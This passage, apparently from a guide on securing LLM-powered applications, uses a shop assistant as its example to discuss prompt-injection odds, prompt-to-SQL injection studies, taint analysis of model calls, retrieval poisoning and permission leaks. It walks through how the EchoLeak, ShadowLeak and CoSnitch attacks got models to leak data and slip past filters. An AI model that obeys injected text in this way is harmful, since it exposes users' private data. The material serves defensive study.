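Suppose that a single injection attempt against the shop's assistant succeeds 0.5% of the time, so that it fails 99.5% of the time. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that 200 attempts all fail is 0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

```
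1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63
```

or 63%. In general, *n* independent attempts with success rate *p* succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 0.5%, the attacker has better-than-even odds after 139 attempts.

If better training cuts the success rate to 0.05%, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds drops to about 10%, and the attacker needs 1,386 attempts for better-than-even odds. This helps, but a script can send 1,386 chat messages in a day unless the shop limits them. A correctly parameterised query never treats a typed surname as SQL, however many times someone tries.

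Detectors also help much less when an attacker can make many attempts. In the stronger coding test, the probes cut the success rate against Fable 5.1 from 57% of attempts to 13%. But with 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker still succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes.

The formula can be too pessimistic because real attempts are not independent. Some applications are harder to attack than others, so successes cluster. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time against one shop and never against another, the average rate is 0.5%. After 200 attempts on each, the attacker has an 87% chance of having broken into the first shop and no chance with the second. The average is 43%, well below the 63% the formula gives.

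Test results show the same pattern. With the probes on, 0.39% of the original Shade's attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. The formula predicts that 200 attempts at that rate would break about 22 of the 40 scenarios, but Shade broke 11. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. This is little comfort to the shop unless it knows that its own assistant is one of the hard cases, since a few attempts may be enough to break an easy one.

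The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who sees the assistant refuse one wording can try another, so the fiftieth attempt may have a much better chance than the first. The improvement in Shade shows how large that effect can be, though Shade learned before the test began. An attacker can also reuse a wording that works, so one success may lead to hundreds. A ticket that fools the assistant in O'Brien's session will probably fool it in the next customer's too, since the same model reads the same text.

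Repeated attempts can expose the attacker. David C expects most attackers will need to refine their attacks, and advises developers to watch for failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker early. If the shop notices and closes the account after 20 attempts, the odds of success within 200 no longer matter.

### How often attackers try

All of these rates assume that someone attacks. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's figures measure successful attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

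There is much less evidence on how often people attack real applications. David C wrote in December 2025 of regular reports of prompt injection against systems built on generative AI, and OWASP puts it first on its list of risks for applications that use language models, but neither gives a rate. Anthropic's probes run on real traffic, so the company presumably sees some real attempts, but the injection chapters of its Fable 5.1 card and OpenAI's Astra card contain only test results.

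The companies that publish test results also have an interest in them. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models, and benefit from showing that each new one is more resistant to attack. Gray Swan's business is testing for such attacks, so it benefits when customers take the threat seriously. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and Anthropic published a 91% success rate for attacks on one of its own models. But even if a company reported every test honestly, the shop could still have no idea how many attacks to expect.

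The number of successful attempts depends heavily on that missing number, the share of chats that contain an attempt. Suppose the shop's assistant handles 100,000 chats a month and an average attempt succeeds 0.5% of the time. If one chat in 10,000 contains an attempt, the shop faces ten attempts a month and can expect one to succeed about every 20 months. If one chat in 100 contains an attempt, the shop faces 1,000 a month and can expect five to succeed each month, even though the model is the same.

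The shop could try to count the attempts itself. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. Staff or software would then have to search the logs for attacks, and would tend to miss those that look like ordinary complaints about kettles.

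## What happens when model output becomes a query or command?

So far the shop's assistant has looked up orders through `read_order`, which takes an order number and runs a query that a programmer wrote. O'Brien might also ask which orders arrived late this year, or how much the household has spent on kettles. The shop can't write a function for every question, so suppose it adds a tool that runs any SQL query the model writes. Developers call this text-to-SQL. It makes the assistant much more useful, but the standard defence against SQL injection no longer protects the database.

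### Why parameterised queries stop helping

A parameterised query protects the surname search because a programmer fixes the command before anyone types a surname. With the new tool, the orchestrator gives the model the names of the tables and columns, O'Brien's question, and an instruction to return only the orders of customer 77. The model might then write:

```
SELECT order_id, delivered FROM orders
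WHERE customer_id = 77 AND delivered > promised
```

A chat message or a retrieved ticket that fools the model could lead it to write this instead:

```
SELECT order_id, delivered FROM orders
WHERE delivered > promised
```

Both queries are valid SQL, and neither contains a stray quotation mark to escape. The second lacks the condition about customer 77, but the database would still run it because that condition existed only in the model's instructions. The shop could tell the model to write `customer_id = ?` and have code fill in the 77, but the model could still leave the condition out. Placeholders stop a value from changing the command, but they don't help when untrusted text has already influenced the command itself.

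*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists parameterised queries as a countermeasure, alongside read-only execution and checks on the model's output. Parameterised queries do work if the shop goes back to writing the commands itself. For example, a programmer could write a query for late orders, and the model would only choose it and supply a year. The assistant could not then answer questions that nobody had anticipated.

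### Moving the ownership check into the database

A query written by the model bypasses the ownership check in the shop's server code, and the server's shared database account can read every customer's orders. The second query therefore returns the late orders of all customers, and the model can include them in its answer.

The shop can instead put the ownership check in the database with row-level permissions, which are rules attached to a table that determine which rows each user can see or change. In PostgreSQL, the rule would look roughly like this:

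```
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
USING (customer_id = signed_in_customer())
```

Here `signed_in_customer()` stands for a function that returns the customer whose cookie the orchestrator looked up. Once the shop switches the rule on, the database applies the condition to every query on the table. Both queries above then return only O'Brien's late orders, whatever text was in the model's input when it wrote the queries.

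PostgreSQL exempts a table's owner from these rules by default, so the assistant needs to connect under a different account. The function must also read the customer's identity from somewhere that the model's SQL can't change. Applications often keep it in a session setting, which any SQL on the same connection may be able to overwrite. A separate database login for each customer avoids that problem but requires managing many logins.

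Row-level permissions also leave the model able to do everything O'Brien is allowed to do. If the model reads a stranger's ticket in O'Brien's session, the ticket can still lead the model to fetch O'Brien's address, or to change it if the database account has write access. But the model can't reach other customers' records, which is most of the benefit for the shop. The database's rules don't cover the refund and email tools, which use other credentials.

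Writing the permissions into the prompt is a poor substitute. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei and colleagues (2026) assembled 21,502 test cases across 53 databases. Each case pairs a question with a job role, and the prompt states which columns and operations that role may use. These instructions did not reliably prevent unauthorised SQL, even though the questions were ordinary ones and no attacker was involved. Sometimes a model reasoned correctly about the policy and then wrote a query that broke it.

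Fei and colleagues conclude that enforcement should stay in the database, but they also point out that it can block reasonable questions. In their example, a sales analyst asks which departments earn the most per employee. The model writes a sensible query that reads the employee table, the database rejects it, and the analyst gets an error instead of an answer or an explanation. Row-level rules can lead to a wrong answer with no error. If O'Brien asks how many of these kettles the shop has sold, the database counts only O'Brien's orders, and the assistant may report that the shop has sold one.

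### Prompt-to-SQL injection in tests

In *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) studied what happens without such rules. They built a small job-listing site with a GPT-3.5 chatbot, using LangChain, a popular library for connecting models to databases and other tools. The chatbot's database account could access every table and run any kind of statement. One version ran a single query for each question, and the other was an agent that could run several. They ran each attack 20 times.

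| Attack | Success, single query | Success, agent | Defences that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table; prompt has no rule against it | 100% | 100% | Query checking |
| Change records; no rule against it | 100% | 100% | Query checking |
| Copy out a table; no rule against it | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, preloading |
| Write to the database despite a rule in the prompt | 100% | 100% | Query checking |
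| Read another user's data despite a rule in the prompt | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, preloading |
| Text in a job advert makes the chatbot give other users a false answer | 100% | 60% | Second model |
| Text in a job advert makes the chatbot change a user's email address and hide it | Not possible | 100% | Query checking, second model |

The first three attacks hardly count as prompt injection, because LangChain's default instructions did not forbid them and the attacker only had to ask. Even a model that perfectly distinguished instructions from data might comply, since the request came from the user.

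The other four attacks had to get past rules in the prompt. Pedro and colleagues repeated them on GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. Guanaco and Tulu made too many mistakes to work as agents, but the attacks succeeded wherever the two ran well enough to test. All four attacks worked on the other models, including GPT-3.5, except that one only partly worked on PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Those two changed the victim's email address but failed to hide the change, because they either mentioned it in the answer or kept repeating the update. GPT-4 was the hardest to attack successfully and required more elaborate wording.

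All seven models are old, and the leading models of 2026 resist injection far better, so these success rates are weak evidence about a chatbot built today. They are better evidence about the design, in which the database account had unrestricted privileges and other users were protected only if the model followed a sentence in its prompt.

The researchers also hired two security analysts to attack local copies of five open-source applications, giving each analyst up to three hours per application. Most of the applications ran with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The analysts succeeded in 22 of 23 cases, counting each possible attack on each pairing of application and model as one case. A small model the researchers trained to write attacks succeeded in 11. The researchers chose the applications from GitHub largely by popularity, so the result shows that the flaw existed in real software but not how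 common it was.

Two of the five applications had simple limits that did not depend on the model and made some attacks impossible. Dataherald's code rejected any query that would write to the database. Na2SQL ran exactly one query per question, so text hidden in a record could not trigger a second one.

### Four defences and their gaps

Pedro and colleagues built four defences as extensions to LangChain. One of them, query checking, parses the model's SQL and allows only statements that read data. It takes 0.7 milliseconds on average, but it still allows a query that reads everyone's orders.

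Query rewriting deals with those reads by replacing each sensitive table in the query with a smaller one containing only the current user's rows, which takes 1.87 milliseconds on average. The effect is close to row-level permissions, but the rewriting happens outside the database. It covers only the tables a developer has listed, and the rewriting program has to understand every form of SQL the database accepts.

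Preloading puts the user's own data into the prompt so the model has less need to query the database. This makes prompts longer and more expensive, and it suits only small amounts of data. In the researchers' version, the model could still write a query if it found the preloaded data insufficient.

The fourth defence is a second model that checks query results before they reach the chatbot's model. It caught 99.55% of 1,120 malicious texts and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. Each check added about 0.43 seconds. However, GPT-4 had generated the harmless results, and many of the malicious texts were machine-made variations on the analysts' attacks. Pedro and colleagues acknowledge that an attack aimed at the second model might get past it.

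It is also the only one of the four that helps against false answers. When text in a job advert makes the chatbot report that there are no vacancies, the SQL is harmless and the user is allowed to read every row, so no check on the query can detect the attack.

Database permissions are missing from this list because they are set in the database, whereas the researchers were extending LangChain. An earlier version of the study, *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, included them among its four defences. The published paper's first recommendation to developers is to use parameterised queries or fixed functions instead of letting the model write SQL. Its second is to combine protections in the application with the lowest possible database privileges.

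In a later magazine article, *Words Become SQL*, the same researchers (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) write that public reports of attackers destroying customer databases this way "remain rare", and suggest that companies may not be disclosing them. They cite three catalogued vulnerabilities in the libraries that connect models to databases, and cases where attackers bypassed tools meant to be read-only. They conclude that "complete protection remains elusive" and that checks outside the model are still necessary. They do not count GPT-4's greater resistance as a defence, because a determined attacker still got through.

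### Web pages and shell commands

Model output can do damage in languages other than SQL. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) examines eight classic web vulnerabilities and finds that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts whatever it receives, rather than creating the flaw itself.

**Web pages.** A browser runs any script it finds in a page. In one demonstration, DeepSeek's chat page inserted the model's answer as code, so a script in the answer could read the token that kept the user signed in. The shop's chat page can still use the old remedy of encoding the answer so that the browser displays it as text. This works because programmers write the page and the model only supplies words to go in it.

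**Shell commands.** A shell is a program that runs typed commands. Some tools build a shell command by appending the model's argument to a string, and certain characters in the argument can then start a second command. A programmer can avoid this by naming the program in code and passing the argument separately, as with a query parameter.

Neither remedy helps when a tool's purpose is to run whatever the model writes, as with the shop's free-form SQL tool or a coding agent with shell access. Such tools have no fixed command to protect, so the remaining defence is to limit what any command can do, for instance by running it in an isolated environment under an account with few privileges.

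### Following untrusted text through a program

Before releasing the assistant, the shop wants to know which untrusted text can reach a dangerous operation. For ordinary code, developers can find this out with taint analysis. An analyst marks the places where untrusted data enters, called sources, and the dangerous operations, called sinks. A tool then follows the data through every assignment and function call, and warns if a path leads from a source to a sink without a check that makes the data safe. In the surname search that builds its query by joining strings, the tool would follow the surname into the query string and then into the database.

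Now suppose the program puts a delivery note into a prompt:

```
note  = order["delivery_note"]                 # source
query = model("Write a query for: " + note)
database.run(query)                            # sink
```

To trace data through the second line, the software must determine whether `note` affects the result of `model`. Large programs contain too many functions to analyse afresh at each call, so the software relies on summaries that list which inputs of a function flow to which outputs. *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (2026) explains that an analysis can prove that no leak exists only if it is sound, meaning it includes every flow that could happen, even if that means including some that can't.

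A model call has no code to derive such a summary from. According to Xu and colleagues, the widely used tools CodeQL and Semgrep never mark a model call's result as a source, so they stop tracking the data at the second line and the shop gets no warning. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) summarises several studies in which attackers reached old sinks, including databases and shells, through this gap.

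### PRISM

Xu and colleagues designed PRISM to supply the missing summary. They write a model call as

```
o = M(T[p1, ..., pn])
```

where T is the prompt template, p1 to pn are the values that the program inserts into its placeholders, M is the model and o is its output. For each placeholder, PRISM asks whether its content shows up in o. Since M is opaque, the only evidence is a comparison of the inserted value with the output, and PRISM sorts what it finds along two scales. One is how much of the value survives:

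| Level | What survives | With a delivery note as the input |
|---|---|---|
| L4, lexical | The exact words | The answer quotes the note |
| L3, semantic | The meaning, in other words | The model rewrites the note for the courier |
| L2, compressed | The main points | The model shortens a long note to one line |
| L1, signal | One property | The model answers "yes" to whether the parcel needs a signature |
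| L0, blocked or absent | Nothing visible | The model writes about a refund and never uses the note |

The other scale is the form of the output, which can be natural language, a structured format such as JSON, or something executable such as code, SQL or a shell command. The form matters because content that is harmless in a sentence can be dangerous in a command.

Two of the researchers turned these scales into 15 labels, then added ten more labels after going through 200 real examples, including some for patterns the scales had missed. The final 25 include "Translation", "Category Label" and "CLI Commands" (commands for a shell). A placeholder can have several labels, and 76% of the 8,119 in the collection do.

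Three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4) assign the labels separately. They then see each other's reasons for up to three rounds, and PRISM keeps any label that at least two of them support. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the researchers also labelled 200 of the examples, and agreement among all five labellers was 0.72.

A simple rule converts the labels into a yes or no. Four of them mean that the content did not get through: "Ignored", "Missing Context", "Missing Capabilities" and "Policy Refusal". A placeholder is unreachable if all its labels are among those four, and reachable otherwise:

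```
reach(p) = no   if labels(p) ⊆ {Ignored, Missing Context,
                                Missing Capabilities, Policy Refusal}
reach(p) = yes  otherwise
```

The model's output counts as tainted if any reachable placeholder holds tainted data. A placeholder counts as reachable if there is doubt, including when the labellers can't classify it.

### How well PRISM predicts dangerous flows

Xu and colleagues tested PRISM on their 353 pairs of an inserted value and a dangerous operation. In 110 of them, an attacker could actually reach the operation through the value. PRISM first uses the labels to remove placeholders that don't reach the output. For the rest, it uses a model to judge from the ordinary code whether the output reaches the dangerous operation.

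They scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of warnings that are correct) with recall (the share of real routes found):

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Marking every output as tainted finds every route but raises so many false alarms that its F1 is only 47.5%. The best of four models that judged the whole question in one go scored 62.8%. PRISM scored 81.7% with GPT-5.5 doing the second step, from a precision of 72.5% and a recall of 93.6%. That works out at 103 of the 110 routes found, with 39 false alarms. With other models in the second step it scored between 78.6% and 80.5%. (The paper's error analysis mentions 17 misses and 17 false alarms, which doesn't match the published scores for any of the four models.)

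The labels probably account for only a small part of PRISM's advantage. PRISM avoids 204 false alarms that marking everything would raise, but "Ignored" appears on just 30 of the 353 pairs, and only 7% of placeholders in the full collection are unreachable. The second step, where a model reads ordinary code, must therefore remove most of the false alarms. Xu and colleagues do not report a score for that step alone, so it is hard to know how much worse PRISM would do without the labels.

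### CVE-2026-22175

PRISM also correctly classified all six reproducible OpenClaw vulnerabilities before and after the developers' fixes. One of them, CVE-2026-22175, shows that such an attack can cross several boundaries.

OpenClaw asks for approval before it runs shell commands on its user's computer. To avoid repeated requests, the user can choose to always allow a particular program. But some programs, called wrappers, exist mainly to run other programs. OpenClaw's approval code failed to recognise some wrappers, so it stored the approval for the wrapper instead of the program inside. After that, anything run through the same wrapper counted as approved. *CVE-2026-22175 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists the flaw's severity as 7.1 out of 10.

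In the attack that Xu and colleagues describe, a hostile message enters the prompt, the model turns it into a tool call, the approval code lets the call through, and the operating system runs it. Conventional analysis can trace every step except the model's. The approval step is ordinary code, and it failed by reusing the result of an earlier check, which Saltzer and Schroeder warned about in 1975. It is also hard to list every wrapper, or program that runs another program. GitLab's advisory *GHSA-p4x4-2r7f-wjxg* (1 April 2026) describes another case in which the same feature trusted a wrapper and not the program it ran.

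PRISM's labels for the vulnerable version included "Content Expansion", which counts as reachable. PRISM labeled the fixed version "Policy Refusal", and Xu and colleagues write that the patch causes the model to refuse. This is hard to reconcile with OpenClaw's advisory, reproduced in Kodem's *CVE-2026-22175*. According to the advisory, the fix ties each approval to the inner program and denies the request in uncertain cases. That code runs after the model has produced its tool call, so it shouldn't affect whether the model refuses. Some other difference between the two runs may explain the refusal. If so, the hostile message could still have reached the tool call after the fix, and the correct label would have been the same for both versions.

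The perfect score on these cases is also weaker evidence than it looks. It covers only 12 versions, six vulnerable and six fixed, and the labellers saw what each model did with an actual attack. Recognising that an attack succeeded is much easier than predicting it from harmless examples.

### Do the labels hold under attack?

Xu and colleagues describe PRISM as sound relative to its labelling. If the labels never mark a reachable placeholder as unreachable, PRISM never drops a real flow. This is true by construction, but the guarantee depends entirely on the labels, where it would normally depend on a proof about code. Agreement between labellers doesn't show that they are right, since three models can share a mistake. Reviewers judged that 4 of the 30 pairs labelled "Ignored" gave an attacker a real route, though some of the 4 may have had a second label that kept them reachable.

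A bigger problem is that the labels for the 8,119 placeholders are based on plausible, ordinary values, which software filled in after reading the surrounding code. The reviewers of the 353 pairs instead considered what could happen if an attacker fully controlled the value. The two approaches can give different answers, as with the shop's delivery note. The note "leave behind the blue bin" is irrelevant when the model writes a refund query, so the right label is "Ignored". But the same placeholder could also hold a note worded as an instruction, which the model might follow.

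In *Sightline*, a later paper with the same lead author, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) accept that whether a model uses an input depends on the input's value, so their tool produces a new summary for every recorded call. It measures attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, and is trained on labelled examples to recognise which patterns mean that the output used an input. This takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call, whereas having one model label a single placeholder takes about 13 seconds. On four small open models, Sightline removed between 44% and 66% of the false flows while missing about 1% of the real ones. Summaries produced this quickly could also support controls that track untrusted data while an agent runs.

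When Xu and colleagues had other models invent new values for 100 placeholders, the yes-or-no answer stayed the same for 96% to 98% of them, so labels from one ordinary value mostly hold for another. They also prove that the labels need not hold for every value. They construct a case in which the model's attention to an input is only about two parts in a billion, yet a different value in the same place would reverse the output. None of the real flows in their data looked like this, but an attacker would search for such exceptions.

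The 1% figure has a similar limit because it depends on new calls resembling those used to set the threshold, and an attacker can send one that resembles none of them. The shop could sensibly use PRISM or Sightline to decide which warnings to investigate first, but it should keep the row-level rule on its orders table even though the delivery note came back labelled "Ignored".

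## What does retrieval let into the application?

A row-level rule on the orders table doesn't restrict access to the shop's past tickets, which reach the model through the ticket search. Those tickets might contain a stranger's instructions or a neighbour's address. Retrieving either is a failure, but a fix for one often doesn't prevent the other.

### How a ticket reaches the model

Long before O'Brien types anything, an indexing program splits every ticket in the archive into chunks, often of a few hundred words. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program stores the vectors in an index, along with the text of each chunk and labels such as the ticket number.

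When the assistant searches for "kettle arrived cracked", the embedding model turns that phrase into a vector too, and the search software looks for the closest vectors in the index. One common measure of closeness, for vectors of length 1, is to multiply the matching numbers and add up the results. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example:

```
search phrase                     (0.8, 0.6)
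neighbour's cracked-kettle ticket (0.6, 0.8)   0.8×0.6 + 0.6×0.8 = 0.96
O'Brien's late-toaster ticket     (1.0, 0.0)   0.8×1.0 + 0.6×0.0 = 0.80
```

The neighbour's ticket wins, and nothing in the calculation depends on who is asking. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance-authorization gap. In their notation, a safe search returns a document d only if

```
relevance(q, d) > θ   and   P(u, d) = permit
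```

where q is the search phrase, θ is the minimum closeness, and P is the policy that decides whether user u may read d. Ordinary retrieval applies only the condition on the left.

Different people can write and read at each step:

| Step | Who can write | Who can read |
|---|---|---|
| Split tickets into chunks | Anyone who can file a ticket, and staff who reply | The indexing program, which reads the whole archive |
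| Turn chunks into vectors | The embedding model | Whoever runs the embedding model, which may be another company |
| Store the vectors | The indexing program | Anyone with access to the index |
| Find near matches | The model, which chooses the search phrase | The search software, which can compare the phrase with every customer's tickets |
| Fill the context window | The orchestrator | The model and, through its answers, the customer |

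The index needs as much protection as the tickets themselves. Researchers showed in 2023 how to turn a vector's numbers back into most of the original text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the vector store as a trust boundary, since whoever can read it can read the documents. It adds that early releases of several vector databases had no authentication at all. If a shop copies its tickets into such a database, anyone on the internal network could read them, however well the ticket system is protected.

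### Poisoned documents

An outsider who hides an instruction in a support ticket still needs the search to retrieve that ticket from an archive of thousands. This is fairly easy, because the ticket only has to match the question more closely than other relevant tickets do, however many unrelated tickets the archive holds.

In *PoisonedRAG* (USENIX Security 2025), Zou, Geng and colleagues measured how little text an attacker needs to plant to change a model's answers. They chose 100 factual questions and a wrong answer to each, then added five passages per question to a collection of about 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia. Each planted passage had one part that made it resemble the question and another that supported the wrong answer. The model, Google's PaLM 2, gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time.

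The setup favoured the attacker, who knew the question in advance. The system also retrieved only five passages at a time, so the planted ones could take all five places. PaLM 2 is also very old now. But an attacker can predict what the shop's customers will ask, and anyone with an account can file five tickets about cracked kettles.

The planted passages also worked mainly by stating something false, and didn't have to give the model an order. A ticket in the shop's archive could claim that staff always refund cracked kettles, even after 45 days. Training a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text doesn't help much against this, because the shop gave the assistant old tickets so that it would learn from how staff had settled them. The assistant has to distinguish what staff decided from what a customer wrote, and splitting tickets into chunks can remove the information that shows this.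 If the customer's name is at the top of a long ticket and the false claim is at the bottom, the model may receive the claim with no sign of who made it.

### Lost permissions

The other failure can happen without an attacker, even when every component works as programmed. In the shop's ticket system, O'Brien can open only their own tickets. The indexing program runs under an account that can open all tickets, and the index doesn't include the ticket permissions unless a programmer copies them across. O'Brien asks whether the shop usually refunds cracked kettles, and the assistant mentions a customer two streets away who scalded a hand and got a refund.

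Without permission checks, a search of an index shared by several organisations is almost certain to return another organisation's data. When Arceo and Narsing ran such searches, between 98% and 100% of them did so, compared with none when permission checks were switched on.

The shop could give the assistant only the signed-in customer's tickets, as the old search form did. That would also keep out the stranger's planted ticket, at least in O'Brien's sessions, but the assistant could no longer look up how staff had handled similar complaints. A reasonable compromise is a separate collection of short, anonymous notes that staff write about past decisions. Customers could then influence the notes only by persuading a staff member.

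### When to check permissions

Developers can deal with permissions when they index a document, while the search runs, or after it has found its matches.

| When | What happens | If a permission changes later |
|---|---|---|
| At indexing | The program copies each ticket's permissions into labels on its chunks, or leaves restricted tickets out | The old permission stays in the index until the program updates it |
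| During the search | The software considers only the chunks that the customer may read | The change takes effect when the labels change, or at once if the search reads live permissions |
| After the search | The orchestrator asks the ticket system about each match before the model sees it | The change takes effect at the next search |

Suppose the shop lets members of a household see each other's tickets, and O'Brien's former housemate leaves the household account on a Monday. If the indexing program runs on Sunday nights, the housemate's chats can still retrieve the household's tickets for the rest of the week, because the filter applied during the search uses an outdated label. Arceo and Narsing avoid this problem by assuming that a document's owner never changes after indexing. That assumption is roughly true for a ticket that belongs to one customer, but much less so for a company's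 shared folders.

*Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) measured an average delay of 3.54 milliseconds between updating a document's metadata and updating its vector when the two were stored in separate systems. Keeping both in one database and updating them in a single transaction removed the delay. Some defences also fail when 5% to 10% of the labels are wrong, according to *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems.

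Checking permissions after the search applies the most current ones, but it can leave the model with no tickets. If the 20 closest matches to "kettle arrived cracked" all belong to other customers, the check removes all 20, and the model never receives O'Brien's relevant ticket, which ranked 21st. Arceo and Narsing warn that this problem gets worse as the collection grows, and recommend databases that can filter during the search.

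The evidence on whether a late check leaks text is mixed. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites a study in which a late check exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), a study of what assistants store about their users, also tested a late check but found no forbidden items in the text that reached the model. The two studies may have counted different things as exposure. Text that fails a late check has already left the index and reached the orchestrator, and some researchers would count that as exposure even though the text doesn't reach the model.

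A simpler risk is a bug in the filters that programmers write in application code. When *Beyond Similarity Search* simulated such bugs, 0.2% of 1,000 queries leaked another group's data, while row filtering in PostgreSQL leaked none. At that rate, 100,000 chats a month would produce 200 leaks, but the rate depends on which mistakes the simulation included, so it isn't a forecast.

Database filters can also leak the data they hide. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) shows that some databases, including PostgreSQL, may run a user's query over all the data and remove the forbidden rows afterwards. The user never sees those rows, but small differences in timing can reveal what they contain. In the search engines Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, the scores of permitted results give similar clues. With enough varied queries, an attacker can reconstruct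 entire hidden records. This is another reason for the shop to be careful with the tool that runs any SQL the model writes. A ticket search that accepts only a phrase gives an attacker much less control over the query, and variation in the model's response time would make small timing differences harder to measure.

The shop would do best to filter during the search and then check permissions for the few remaining tickets against the live ticket system. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also recommends checking permissions again before retrieved text reaches the model. Even then, a ticket retrieved into a chat on Monday morning stays in that chat's history after the housemate loses access at noon, unless the orchestrator rechecks permissions for the history at every turn.

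### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security told Microsoft that they could steal a company's data by sending one of its employees an email. The target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by retrieving text from their mail, files and chats. The flaw is now catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, and its discoverers named it EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how the attack got past a series of controls:

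| Boundary | Control | How the attack crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet to mailbox | Ordinary email security | The email was plain text with no malware |
| Mailbox to context window | A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The instructions seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Email text to the employee's other data | None that stopped it | The model followed the email and picked out the most sensitive information in its context |
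| Model to the employee's screen | A filter that removes links to outside websites | The model wrote the link in a less common format that the filter missed |
| Browser to network | A list of domains from which the page may load images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch other addresses on request |
| Microsoft's service to the attacker | None | The address contained the stolen data, so it appeared in the log of the attacker's server |

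The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email. They didn't have to open it or click on anything, because browsers load images automatically. To make retrieval more likely, the researchers made the email long and divided it into sections on common workplace topics. Copilot's indexing software then split it into chunks, and many of the questions an employee might ask were close to at least one of them. The email also got Copilot to leave it out of the answer's sources, so the employee would have seen little more than a broken image.

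No permission check on retrieval would have stopped this, because the employee was allowed to read the email and all the files. The flaw was that an outsider's text determined what happened to an insider's data, which Ravia calls an "LLM scope violation". He compares it to an unprivileged program that uses a privileged one to reach protected files, much as the Tymshare customer used the compiler. Willison (2025) counts the attack as another case of the "lethal trifecta", in which a system combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out.

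Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. The copy of the advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the flaw as fully mitigated, with no customer action required, and marks "Exploited" as "No". Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

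Ravia also reports Microsoft's confirmation that no customers were affected. Outsiders cannot verify this, because Microsoft ran the service and a victim would have had little to notice. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls the attack the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. Here "real-world" means that the attack worked on a live product, and there is no evidence that criminals used it.

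Reddy and Gujral argue that the attack would fail by design if Copilot never used email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. They suggest searching internal sources by default and including outside ones only when the user asks. This seems right for many questions, though an employee who wants to know what a new client has agreed to needs the client's email. The shop can't exclude outside sources as easily, since outsiders write most of its tickets.

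Microsoft seems to have blocked particular routes for taking data out while keeping the basic design. On 3 December 2026, the same research team, now part of Cato Networks, published three more attacks that start with an email and need no click. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes them as coming one year after EchoLeak. The data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft's documentation described a block on outbound traffic from the isolated environment, but the block failed. Microsoft closed the three routes between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers know of no real-world attacks using them.

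ChatGPT has had the same problem as Copilot. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, an attack in which an email with hidden instructions led ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to collect data from a Gmail inbox and send it to an attacker's website. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring on the victim's computer or network could have missed it. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in August 2025.

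### Stored memory

An EchoLeak email can take effect only when a search retrieves it. Many assistants also save notes for later sessions, and an attacker may need to get text into those notes only once.

Suppose the shop's assistant saves a short note after each chat, and every later chat can search the notes. In one session it reads a stranger's ticket, treats its claim about 45-day refunds as true, and writes a note that cracked kettles qualify for a refund after the normal deadline. Staff later find the ticket and delete it, but the note remains. It looks like the shop's own record of its policy, with no mention of the stranger. To remove the false claim, staff would need a record of which tickets the model had read before it wrote each note.

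Researchers have used stored memory in an attack on a real product. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported that the security company Varonis had used a chain of flaws called CoSnitch to leak sensitive data from Copilot. The chain combined malicious links with text planted in Copilot's persistent memory. Microsoft fixed the chain, tracked as CVE-2026-24301, on its servers.

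Items stored in memory can also lose their permissions. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* compared ways of choosing which stored items to give a model. With no permission check, 82,266 of 100,000 contexts (82%) contained at least one item that the user was not allowed to see, and together they held 220,385 such items. When the software checked permissions before ranking the items, none of 200,000 contexts contained an item that the user was not allowed to see.

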